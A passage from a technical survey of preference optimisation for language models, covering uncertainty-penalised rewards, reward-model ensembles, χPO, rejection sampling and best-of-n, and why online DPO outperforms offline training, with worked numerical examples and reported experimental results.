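For example, suppose the reference policy is equally likely to produce two answers, one more detailed than the baseline and the other funnier. Their estimated rewards are 0.3 and 0.5, respectively. The data contain many comparisons that test detail but few that test humour, so the uncertainties are 0.1 for the detailed answer and 0.5 for the funny one. At β = 0.1, the ordinary Gibbs policy makes the funny answer 7.4 times as likely as the detailed one. With c = 1, the penalised scores are 0.2 for the detailed answer and 0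 for the funny one, so the detailed answer becomes 7.4 times as likely.

The other version penalises the policy as a whole, using the uncertainty of its average features. If a policy's answers are one unit funnier than the baseline half the time and one unit less funny the other half, its average humour equals the baseline's. The unknown value of humour then cancels, so there is no penalty. Penalising each answer separately would still subtract 0.5c from every score.

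Theorem 1 of Xiong and colleagues bounds how far the learned policy π̂ can fall short of any other policy π. Write U(π) for the uncertainty of the policy's average features. With high probability, the version that penalises whole policies satisfies

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2c·U(π).

The proof starts from the fact that a policy's true value, relative to the baseline, lies within c·U of its estimate. Subtracting c·U from the estimate therefore gives a lower bound that is at most 2c·U below the true value. The learned policy has the highest lower bound, and its true value is at least that high. Another policy π can therefore beat it by no more than the gap between π's true value and π's own lower bound, which is at most 2c·U(π).

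The bound does not depend on how well the data cover the learned policy's responses, which matters because the overestimates that optimisation finds are errors on those responses. If the baseline is the reference policy's average, U is zero for the reference, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the reference even when the data are poor. The bound for penalising each response separately replaces U(π) with the average uncertainty of π's responses, which is never smaller, and subtracts β·KL(π ‖ π̂). This version lacks the guarantee against the reference, but developers can use its penalised reward directly in PPO.

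It also leads to a modified DPO loss. The derivation is the same as DPO's, except that the policy's implicit reward now equals r − cΓ, up to a constant for each prompt. The labels, however, depend on r itself, so the loss has to add the penalty back:

L(π) = −Σ log σ( β log(π(a_w|x)/π_ref(a_w|x)) − β log(π(a_l|x)/π_ref(a_l|x)) + cΓ(x, a_w) − cΓ(x, a_l) ).

The margin penalises uncertainty in the preferred response, even though that uncertainty enters with a plus sign. Suppose the labels imply a reward difference of 0.5, and the penalties are 0.4 for the preferred response and 0.1 for the rejected one. The margin then accounts for 0.3 of the difference, leaving 0.2 for the policy. At β = 0.1, training raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one by a factor of e² ≈ 7 instead of e⁵ ≈ 148. Xiong and colleagues print the margin with the correct sign but leave out the minus sign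 in front of the logarithm, so minimising their formula as printed would push the policy towards the rejected responses.

The modified loss includes Γ only for responses in the stored pairs. It can therefore penalise a response outside the dataset only through parameters shared with the stored responses, and a neural network may not generalise the penalty correctly.

### Ensembles and supervised losses

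Since Γ has no exact formula for a neural network, researchers commonly train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested two pessimistic ways to combine the scores of five reward models. One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With best-of-n, neither method showed any over-optimisation, whereas averaging alone did when 25% of the labels were wrong. With PPO, both pessimistic methods reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

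Training and running several reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that needs less, in which one network has three output layers that each produce a score. In PPO runs with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, this design also reduced over-optimisation compared with a single score. All these methods detect only the errors on which the models disagree. If no comparison in the dataset penalises flattery, every member of the ensemble may overrate it by about the same amount.

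Liu and colleagues avoid estimating uncertainty altogether. They choose the best policy against an adversarial reward function, one that fits the labels reasonably well but gives the policy as little advantage as possible over a baseline. They prove that, under mild conditions, one can first find the best policy for each reward function and then choose the reward function. The best policy is the Gibbs policy π_r, with value β log Z, so its advantage over the baseline is

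β log Z − E_base[r(a)] = −β · E_base[log(π_r(a)/π_ref(a))].

Apart from a constant, this is the supervised loss for imitating the baseline's responses. Regularized Preference Optimization therefore adds this loss to the DPO loss, often on the preferred responses. In the example with a, b and c, the added term is −log π(a), and the only solution now gives a all the probability. By contrast, raising β in ordinary DPO changes the size of each training step but not its direction.

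Liu and colleagues report that the method outperformed DPO on two chat benchmarks with 7-billion-parameter models. However, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that theoretical guarantees like the method's assume a convex set of policies, meaning that mixing the probabilities of any two available policies gives another available policy. Language models with a fixed architecture do not have this property, and Huang and colleagues construct a case where the method fails without it.

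### Is the KL penalty too weak?

Huang and colleagues argue that KL divergence measures the wrong thing. What matters offline is how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. Suppose its root-mean-square error on the reference's responses is ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on the responses of π is at most ε√C, where

C = E_π[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)].

Apart from constants, C is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so extreme values have little effect on it. Suppose a policy gives 10% of its probability to a response that the reference produces with probability one in a million, and otherwise follows the reference. Its KL divergence is only 1.06, but C is about 10,000, so an error of 0.01 could grow to 1. Best-of-ten sampling has a larger KL divergence, 1.4, but it never makes a response more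 than ten times as likely, so C is at most 10.

Their method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. This changes the DPO loss by replacing log z with z + log z, where z = π/π_ref, and clipping extreme values. The KL term is still needed because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce probabilities to exactly zero, which invalidates the substitution behind DPO. With rewards between 0 and 1, the new optimal policy can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of roughly 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1 this limit is about 11, compared with 22,000 under KL alone.

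An example from their paper shows what this can achieve. There are four responses and 100 comparisons drawn from the reference policy. The two rare responses have a combined probability of 1%, so again there is a 13% chance that neither appears. The learner has prior information that one of the two is excellent and the other worthless, but the data don't show which, and it guesses wrong. At β = 0.1, the policies are as follows.

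| Response | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 93% |
| Familiar, poor | 0 | 0 | 49% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Rare, excellent | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.003% | 0.04% |
| Rare, worthless | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 60% | 2.9% |
| *Expected true reward* | | | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

DPO ends up worse than the reference and lowers the probability of both responses in the data. χPO uses the same mistaken rewards but moves most of the probability to the decent, familiar response.

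The example assumes, however, that the learner guesses wrong. If it guesses correctly, DPO scores 0.80 and χPO only 0.50. Pessimism here limits the loss from a wrong guess, but its average score over both guesses is slightly lower than DPO's. Its value depends on how bad untested responses usually are. For language models they are probably worse on average than in this example, since most text that a well-trained reference model rarely produces is rare because it is poor.

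A larger β would also have helped DPO, whose reward after the wrong guess is 0.42 at β = 0.22. But Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which DPO does badly at every β. They prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs grows with C for the policy it has to match, whereas for DPO it can grow with the largest C of any available policy. The best β depends on C, which the developer doesn't know, and without it the bound on χPO's shortfall grows in proportion to C instead of √C. Huang and colleagues also prove that if preferences need not come from a reward, no offline algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of a single policy.

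### The price of pessimism

Pessimism treats an excellent response and a terrible one the same if the data contain neither. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, a reward model that scored the untested best response 0 led to a policy that produced it about once in 1,400 tries. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty of 0.5 from that score reduces this to about once in 200,000. The policy is hardly any worse, falling short of the optimum by 0.28 in both cases. But if the developer later collects comparisons from this policy, they are even less likely to include the best response.

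With perfectly accurate rewards and β = 0.1, even χPO gives the rare response a probability of only 8%, whereas the KL-regularised optimum gives it 94%. Lowering β to 0.01 raises χPO's figure to 53% but weakens its protection against overrated responses.

No other way of using the same data would remove the underlying limit. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation s. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses, and the labels contain no information about any others. The best a policy can do is to choose the best of the responses that appeared, which improves the expected reward by at most

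s·√(2 log(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. This is where the slow growth with √(log M) comes from. Real reward models generalise between similar responses, so the limit does not apply to them literally. It also assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about their rewards. Aouad and colleagues leave open how much better a learner could do by using early labels to decide which responses to compare next.

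## How far does rejection sampling go without new labels?

A developer who has spent the whole labelling budget can still generate new responses. Rejection sampling draws many responses from the reference policy, keeps those that a reward model scores highly, and trains on them. The new training pairs have only pseudo-labels from the reward model, so any improvement must come from making better use of the existing labels.

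Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) proposed a version called RSO in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. They argue that DPO should learn from comparisons between responses from the optimal policy, whereas stored comparisons usually come from other models. RSO tries to generate the optimal policy's responses by sampling from the Gibbs policy of the learned reward.

### Sampling from the Gibbs policy

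In its ideal form, RSO handles each prompt as follows.

1. Draw a response a from the reference policy.
2. Keep it with probability exp((r̂(a) − r_max)/β), where r̂ is the learned reward and r_max is the highest reward any response can get.
3. Repeat until there are enough responses.
4. Pair them up, let the reward model pick the winner of each pair, and train on the pairs with the DPO loss.

The probability of drawing a response a and then keeping it is π_ref(a) · exp((r̂(a) − r_max)/β). This is proportional to the response's probability under the Gibbs policy, so the kept responses follow that policy exactly. Rejection sampling does not require computing the normalising constant Z.

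The drawback is that the filter discards many responses. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, where the reference gives the best response only 1% of the time, the filter keeps every copy of the best response, 0.7% of the uncommon ones and 0.005% of the common ones, or about one draw in 94 overall. The largest ratio of a response's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference is also about 94. Because the filter can only discard responses, it has to discard nearly all the others to make the best one 94 times as frequent.

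In general the acceptance rate is exp(−g/β), where g is the gap between r_max and β log Z, a kind of average reward that gives extra weight to high scores. In the example g is 0.454, although the ordinary average reward is 0.945 below the maximum. Xiong and colleagues consider a gap of 1, which is realistic if almost every draw scores 1 below the best. At β = 0.1 the acceptance rate is then exp(−10), or about one in 22,000.

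### RSO in practice

Liu and colleagues draw 64 candidates per prompt and keep eight. The highest possible reward is unknown, so the algorithm uses the highest score among the candidates. After each pass it removes the responses it has kept from the candidates and recalculates the maximum, which guarantees that every pass keeps at least one. The method therefore always finds eight responses, but they no longer follow the Gibbs policy. The proof that they do applies only as the number of candidates goes to infinity.

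The difference can be large. Suppose the three responses in the example stand for three kinds of answer, each with many possible wordings. Of 64 draws, an average of 0.64 are of the best kind. The algorithm keeps all of these, but they make up on average only 8% of the eight kept responses, compared with 94% under the Gibbs policy. For 53% of prompts, none of the 64 draws is of the best kind.

In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter policy and used an 11-billion-parameter ranking model to score and label the responses. They compared three sources of training pairs, all with the DPO loss. The table gives the percentage of responses that beat the dataset's reference text, as judged by a separate "gold" reward model and by a large language model.

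| Training pairs | Reddit summaries: gold model | Reddit summaries: judge | Dialogue: gold model | Dialogue: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored human comparisons (ordinary DPO) | 76.1 | 67.7 | 36.1 | 24.0 |
| Reference policy's responses, pseudo-labels | 78.1 | 69.0 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| Rejection-sampled responses, pseudo-labels (RSO) | 82.2 | 71.9 | 59.2 | 41.0 |

The rejection step added very little on dialogue, where nearly all the improvement came from replacing the stored pairs with new responses and pseudo-labels. Rejection helped more on summaries, but a knockout tournament among all 64 candidates, without rejection, still reached 71.1% with the same judge. The gold model's results are weak evidence by themselves, because the team trained it on the same data as the ranking model and the two may make the same mistakes.

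Human raters gave RSO a clearer advantage. When they chose the best of three responses, they picked RSO's 48% of the time for summaries and ordinary DPO's 21%. For dialogue, the figures were 31% and 15%. The raters chose summaries from the policy trained on unfiltered reference responses only 10% of the time, disagreeing with both automatic measures.

The amount of filtering, set by β, also matters. A low β keeps only the top-scoring responses, which is risky if the reward model is inaccurate, while a high β keeps almost everything. Of the four values tested on summaries (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), 0.5 worked best. The team used a much smaller coefficient, 0.05, in the DPO loss. Since that coefficient determines the loss's target policy, the training responses came from a policy that favoured high-reward responses less strongly than the target did.

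### Reaching the target in stages

Xiong and colleagues warn that with a fixed number of candidates and a low acceptance rate, the kept responses may approximate the target so badly that RSO does worse than ordinary DPO. Their remedy, multi-step RSO, uses a series of intermediate Gibbs policies with decreasing β. At each stage, the algorithm filters responses from the current model to approximate the next policy in the series, then trains on them with DPO. The next stage samples from the newly trained model.

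With a gap of 1 and β = 0.1, they divide the path into 11 steps, each with an acceptance rate of exp(−10/11), or about 0.40. The three-response example needs only five steps to reach the same rate:

| Stage | β | Probability of the best response |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 1% |
| 1 | 1.02 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 6.2% |
| 3 | 0.31 | 15% |
| 4 | 0.21 | 38% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 94% |

The saving depends on training a model after every stage. Filtering the same draws 11 times would keep 0.40¹¹ of them, which is again about one in 22,000. A trained model can produce as many responses of the new kind as the next stage needs, so collecting 1,000 responses at each of 11 stages takes about 27,000 draws, instead of the 22 million needed to collect 1,000 in a single step. But each model has to match its intermediate policy reasonably well. If one stage loses the best response, later stages start from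 a model that rarely produces it.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes a similar choice between filtering and training. Its method filters the output of a model already optimised against an imperfect reward. The acceptance rate can be as low as exp(−S/β), where S is the largest bonus the method can give a response. When this rate is too low, the paper suggests adding the bonus to the reward and fine-tuning instead. In small test cases, fine-tuning reproduced the target distribution to numerical precision, including cases where rejection would have needed too many draws to be practical.

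### An experiment with and without fresh labels

Xiong and colleagues compared these methods with one that collects new labels during training. They used the 3-billion-parameter model Open-LLaMA-3B-V2 and prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful dialogues. The reward model UltraRM-13B, rather than human annotators, supplied both the labels and the gold reward for evaluation.

Every preference method used the same number of labels, about 77,000. The offline methods had all of them from the start. The hybrid method started with 25,000 and added the other 52,000 over three rounds, comparing responses from its latest policy with responses from the starting model. All methods used β = 0.1. The team chose the best DPO model by its gold reward on validation prompts, which made the baseline stronger.

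| Method | Gold reward | Gold reward, unfamiliar prompts | GPT-4 score against DPO | GPT-4 score, unfamiliar prompts | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.27 | −0.21 | – | – | – |
| DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 241 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 275 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 240 |
| Hybrid, with fresh labels | 2.67 | 2.46 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 263 |

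The GPT-4 score counts a win as 1 and a tie as a half. The unfamiliar prompts came from another dataset, UltraFeedback.

Multi-step RSO improved on DPO by 0.44, or 85% of the hybrid method's 0.52, while single-step RSO gained only 0.10. In this experiment, repeating the cycle of sampling and training therefore mattered far more than fresh labels did. Multi-step RSO's gold reward also fell less on unfamiliar prompts, by 0.18, compared with 0.21 for the hybrid and 0.44 for DPO.

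GPT-4 preferred the hybrid by a wider margin on the familiar prompts, but it judged only 100 of them. The standard error of each score is about 0.04, so a difference of 0.08 between the two methods could easily be chance. On unfamiliar prompts, the hybrid's reported score is 0.59, but its counts of wins, losses and ties are identical to RSO's and would give 0.52, so either the score or the counts must be wrong.

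Longer answers may explain part of the hybrid's gain. Its average answer length grew from 161 in the first round to 243 in the second and 263 in the third, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that many preference models favour longer responses. Multi-step RSO's answers were no longer than DPO's, so length cannot explain its advantage.

The simulated annotator probably favours the offline methods. Its preferences come from a neural network that gives every response a single consistent score, and another network can imitate such preferences more easily than those of a varied group of people. Xiong and colleagues prefer human feedback to pseudo-labels during training, because a learned reward becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the data it was trained on.

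### Best-of-n and RAFT

Papers on language models often use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n, which keeps only the top-scoring draw. Liu and colleagues show that RSO turns into this method, or its version that keeps the top k, when β approaches zero. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that best-of-n cannot move further from the reference than

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

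At n = 8 the limit is about 1.2 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The actual divergence can be much smaller. It is 0.68 nats in the three-response example because the eight draws often include several copies of the same response, and choosing between identical copies changes nothing.

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, while the Gibbs policy also depends on the size of the differences between them. Best-of-n also can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was under the reference. In the example, best-of-eight returns the common, uncommon and best responses 43%, 49% and 8% of the time, for an average reward of 0.32. A Gibbs policy with the same KL divergence returns them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, for an average of 0.35. Its average is higher because it shifts more probability to the best response and less to the uncommon one.

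Soft best-of-n, a randomised variant, approaches the Gibbs policy as n grows. It draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds the remaining KL divergence by sinh²(1/(2β))/n for rewards between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1 this is about 5,500/n, so guaranteeing a divergence below 0.01 takes about 550,000 draws. The number of draws needed for a given guarantee still grows exponentially in 1/β.

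Reward-ranked fine-tuning, or RAFT, trains a model to imitate the responses that best-of-n selects, using the ordinary supervised loss, and can then repeat the process with the new model. RAFT doesn't train on the discarded responses, whereas RSO trains on both responses in each pair. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the judge preferred RAFT's output to the reference text 54% of the time for summaries and 25% for dialogue, compared with 72% and 41% for RSO. However, they compared single rounds, and RAFT usually runs for several.

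More rounds would also move RAFT away from the KL-regularised target. If imitation were perfect, best-of-eight applied to a best-of-eight policy would equal best-of-64, and a third round would equal best-of-512. In the example, the model would then produce the best response 99.4% of the time. Nothing in the procedure pulls the model back towards the original reference, so it keeps concentrating on the highest-scoring responses.

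### When more draws make the result worse

This concentration is harmless when the scores are right. But suppose the reference model produces a decent answer with true reward 0.5 on 90% of tries, a good one with true reward 0.9 on almost 10%, and a worthless one, which the reward model scores as 1, once in 1,000 tries. Best-of-n then reaches an average true reward of about 0.86 when n is near 40. By n = 1,000 it picks the worthless answer more often than not, and the average falls to 0.33. At n = 8,192 the average is practically zero.

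Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this failure in general. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference's responses, and let C measure how well the reference covers the policy that best-of-n has to match, with larger values meaning worse coverage. With rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the shortfall in true reward, up to constant factors, by

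C · log(1/ε)/n + ε√n.

The first term falls as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The second rises because a larger sample is more likely to include a response that the reward model badly overrates. A bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) helps explain the square root. It implies that the policy's average probability ratio to the reference is at most n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument behind χPO, the chi-squared method for offline training, then implies that the average reward error can grow by a factor of at most about √(n/2), which is 2 at n = 8 and 64 at n = 8,192.

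Even with the best n, the guaranteed shortfall of best-of-n shrinks only like ε^(2/3) as the error ε falls, and Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-n can do no better. Their lower bound for any method is proportional to ε. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 corresponds to a shortfall of 0.046 at the first rate and 0.01 at the second. Best-of-n achieves the second rate when no response is much more likely under the target policy than under the reference.

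Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, accepts each response with a probability that rises linearly, rather than exponentially, with its score above a threshold. This produces the optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty. The number of draws it needs grows like 1/β rather than exp(1/β), and its guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of draws increases. At β = 0.1 in the three-response example, it accepts about one draw in ten. But it returns the best response only 10% of the time, so it promotes rare responses much less than exponential acceptance does.

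The experiments support the warning about large n more strongly than they support the new pessimistic algorithm. Huang and colleagues drew up to 8,192 responses per question from the small model Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6%, while the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic algorithm by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, and the comparison used the best β for the pessimistic algorithm but a fixed n for best-of-n.

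Whether best-of-n is inferior depends on how success is measured. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use win rate, which counts how often one response beats another, regardless of margin. They find that best-of-n can be statistically optimal on this measure, while earlier alternatives are provably not. Best-of-n remains vulnerable to reward errors, and they propose a variant that removes this weakness and is still optimal. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) again finds that accuracy on school mathematics rises and then falls as n grows, but that it improves steadily with a different pessimistic rule.

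*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) uses pairwise preferences instead of a scalar reward. Its method, Best-of-Nash, estimates the preference between each pair of the N candidates and solves the resulting game. The guarantee still depends on the preference model's error multiplied by a measure of coverage, so allowing for cyclic preferences does not remove the need for good coverage.

### What the filter cannot find

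Rejection sampling explores in a limited sense. In the three-response example, a stored dataset with two responses per prompt has a 2% chance of containing the best response, while 64 new draws have a 47% chance. If the reward model has learned from other prompts what makes such a response good, the filter can select it and training can make it common, even though no annotator saw it for that prompt.

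The reach of rejection sampling depends on the model that generates the candidates. A response with probability one in a million will appear among 64 candidates about once in 16,000 prompts. Multi-step RSO can extend the search, because training on good responses may also raise the probability of similar ones that the reference model almost never generates. But it only shifts the model towards responses that the reward model already favours.

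If the reward model wrongly scores the best response 0, the filter almost never keeps it, because the Gibbs policy for those scores almost never produces it. When the best response does reach a training pair, the other response is nearly always an uncommon one, and the reward model labels the best response as the loser.

When the reward model overrates a response, the filter keeps many copies of it. The same reward model labels every pair that includes those copies, so nothing corrects the mistake.

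## Why do fresh comparisons from the current model help?

Online preference optimisation replaces a fixed set of comparisons with a loop in which each version of the model writes the responses used to train the next. If the true labeller judges these responses, the new labels can correct a reward model's mistakes, which rejection sampling cannot do. But in several experiments, fresh responses had a large advantage even when a fixed reward model supplied every label, so correcting mistakes cannot be the only reason the loop works.

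### The loop

Online DPO repeats four steps.

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample two responses to each from the current policy.
2. Ask the labeller which response is better.
3. Minimise the DPO loss on the labelled pairs.
4. Use the updated policy to write the next batch.

The fully online version uses each batch for a single update, while iterative DPO collects thousands of pairs at a time and makes many updates before generating new pairs.

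Implementations also differ in whether they reuse earlier pairs. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse a version that trains only on the newest batch, whereas Xiong and colleagues keep all earlier pairs in their largest experiment. Both versions keep the original reference policy in the loss.

Some implementations instead replace the reference with the latest model after every round, which changes the target. If every round reaches its optimum exactly, ten rounds at β = 1 with a moving reference produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.1 with the original reference. In the three-response example, those ten rounds would raise the probability of the best response from 1% to 94%. With a fixed reference at β = 1, it would stay at 2.5% after any number of rounds.

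Kim and colleagues observed a mild decline with REBEL, a method that fits differences in reward and updates its reference model. They used AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark in which a language model judges answers against GPT-4's, and measured a win rate that corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third of five rounds and ended at 42.9%, while a version that corrects for the changing reference reached 44.1%. These differences are small, so they are only weak evidence of the problem.

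### Four possible explanations

One explanation is coverage, since fresh pairs provide information about the responses that the current policy writes. The dataset in the earlier example tested detail thoroughly but included only three comparisons of humour, which left an uncertainty of 0.5 about a one-unit difference in humour. If training makes the policy funnier, comparing its answers with those of the reference tests humour directly. Another 96 comparisons between answers that differ by one unit of humour would reduce the uncertainty to 0.1.

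Another possibility is that the data simply contain better responses, because later models write better answers than the model that produced the original dataset.

Fresh labels can also correct reward model errors that the policy has begun to exploit. In the earlier example, the reward model overrated the uncommon response by 0.5, which led the policy to produce it 90% of the time. About 80 true labels comparing it with the common response would be enough to detect the overrating at two standard errors. Collecting those comparisons takes about 100 pairs if one response comes from the policy and the other from the reference, but about 490 if both come from the reference.

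Finally, the problem may lie in the loss function. DPO constrains only the responses in its dataset, so a model trained with a different loss might learn as well from stored pairs as from fresh ones.

### What the first controlled experiments found

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested most of these explanations on four datasets. These covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. An 11-billion-parameter model stood in for the true labeller and relabelled the stored pairs.

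The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on those labels. The online method used the same labels to train a proxy preference model, also with 770 million parameters, which then labelled pairs of responses the policy generated during training. The online method therefore received fresh responses but no new true labels. Both methods used IPO's squared loss.

At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally had higher win rates than the offline ones, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The comparison favoured the offline method in one respect, because the team pooled the offline results over many training settings but used only one setting for the online method.

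Correcting reward errors cannot explain this gap, because the proxy never changed. Its accuracy fell during training as the policy moved away from the responses in the proxy's training data.

To test whether coverage was enough, the team saved every pair from the online run and trained a new policy on them in random order. This policy learned from the same responses and labels as the online policy, but overall it did little better than ordinary offline training, though Chatbot Arena was probably an exception. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm. Coverage of the whole dataset was therefore not enough, and it also mattered that the policy learned from each pair while it was still writing similar responses.

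Better responses did not close the gap either. The original model improved only slightly after training on pairs from the final online policy with true labels, although these responses were much better than its own. Training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the original model.

A plausible reason is that a contrastive loss changes the relative probability of two responses. If the current model gives both a probability of one in a million, training can make the better one a hundred times as likely as the worse one without changing what the model usually writes. This also helps explain why the online policies wrote better responses than the offline policies, even though they ranked only about half of the stored pairs correctly and the offline policies ranked 60% to 70% correctly.

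When the team trained only on the preferred response in each pair, using an ordinary imitation loss, the gap between offline and online training disappeared on Chatbot Arena but persisted on the other datasets tested. With this loss, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so how much the order of the data matters depends on the loss. Increasing the policy's size, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly.

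*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examines when on-policy sampling helps, using small bandit problems, synthetic language tasks and full-scale fine-tuning, again with labels from a learned reward model. On-policy sampling generally helped when the reference model rarely produced the best responses. Offline supervised training could be enough when the reference model produced them often.

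In multi-step rejection sampling, for example, each new model produces a rare good response more often than the last, while the response's frequency in a stored dataset stays the same.

Tajwar and colleagues also found a separate benefit from losses that lower the probability of bad responses. Imitating good responses raises the probability of all of them, but shifts probability away from bad ones only slowly. On-policy sampling and these losses both speed up this shift, and their gains were complementary.

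### How fresh do the responses need to be?

These early experiments compared a fixed dataset with constant regeneration. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested the range in between. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, after every s updates, copied the latest weights into the model that generates responses. Setting s to 1 makes training fully online. In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the responses, so even these runs did not use another model's text.

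For mathematics, a program checked the answers against known solutions. For chat, a fixed 8-billion-parameter reward model scored several responses, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The team also tested GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that makes responses more likely if their rewards are above the group average and less likely if they are below it. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o. The mathematics and chat results come from separate training runs.

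| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
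| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every one, consistent with the finding that slight shuffling does no harm. In chat training, refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable, and refreshing every ten lowered the Arena-Hard score by about seven points. That drop almost disappeared with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, so its size is uncertain.

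Offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's improvement on Math500 but only 24% on AlpacaEval. Part of the chat gap may arise because the chat runs passed over the same 1,000 prompts about 47 times, and online training could provide new responses on every pass.

The similar results for online DPO and GRPO suggest that the choice of loss matters less than the source of the responses. In the team's mathematics experiments, neither adding an imitation loss to DPO nor pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one helped noticeably.

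### What coverage each method needs

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the gap to coverage. They prove that offline contrastive methods such as DPO converge to the optimal policy only if the data cover every possible response, a condition called global coverage. Reinforcement learning with on-policy samples needs only partial coverage, meaning that the data must represent the policies within some KL divergence of the reference.

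The difference arises because DPO never measures the KL divergence of the policy it is training. In the earlier example, where the only comparison shows that a is preferred to b, a policy can therefore minimise the DPO loss while giving 99% of its probability to c, the worst response.

An explicit KL penalty distinguishes between these solutions. Among policies that never produce b, the divergence is smallest, about 0.60, when a and c keep their original ratio of 82 to 18. Giving c 99% of the probability raises the divergence to 2.2. A developer can estimate this penalty from the policy's own responses without labelling them. Song and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid method that applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and a KL penalty to fresh responses.

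This result explains how fresh text can help without fresh labels. But partial coverage can still be hard to achieve, because a small KL divergence does not rule out extreme changes in the probabilities of individual responses. χPO addresses this weakness.

### How each batch can improve the next

Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of the data, whereas Kim and colleagues study how it changes during training. Their analysis assumes labels from the true labeller and policies of the form

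π_θ(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(θ · φ(a)),

where φ(a) lists a response's features and the unknown θ* gives the optimal policy. Let r_k be an upper bound on the distance between θ* and the estimate after k rounds, starting from r₀ = R.

They measure coverage by the spread of responses in each feature direction. C(r) is the largest factor by which the optimal policy's variance in any direction can exceed that of a sampling policy within distance r. It equals 1 when r is zero and never exceeds e^(2r). Apart from a logarithmic factor, their result for one round of online DPO is

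r²_{k+1} = A · C(r_k)/n,

where n is the number of comparisons in the batch and A depends on the problem. A smaller error improves the coverage of the next batch, which reduces the error further.

Suppose R = 4, coverage is as bad as the theory allows, and each batch contains 1,000A comparisons. The bound on the error then falls from 4 to 1.73, 0.18, 0.038 and 0.033 over four rounds. If all four batches came from the reference policy, C would remain at e⁸ ≈ 2,981 and the same formula would give a bound of 0.86. Reaching 0.033 would take about 2,800 such batches.

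The first batch has to be large enough to start this process. With batches a tenth as large, the bound after one round is 5.5, which is worse than the starting value. Forty of these smaller batches contain as many labels as the four large ones, but the theorem does not guarantee any progress because the algorithm discards old data.

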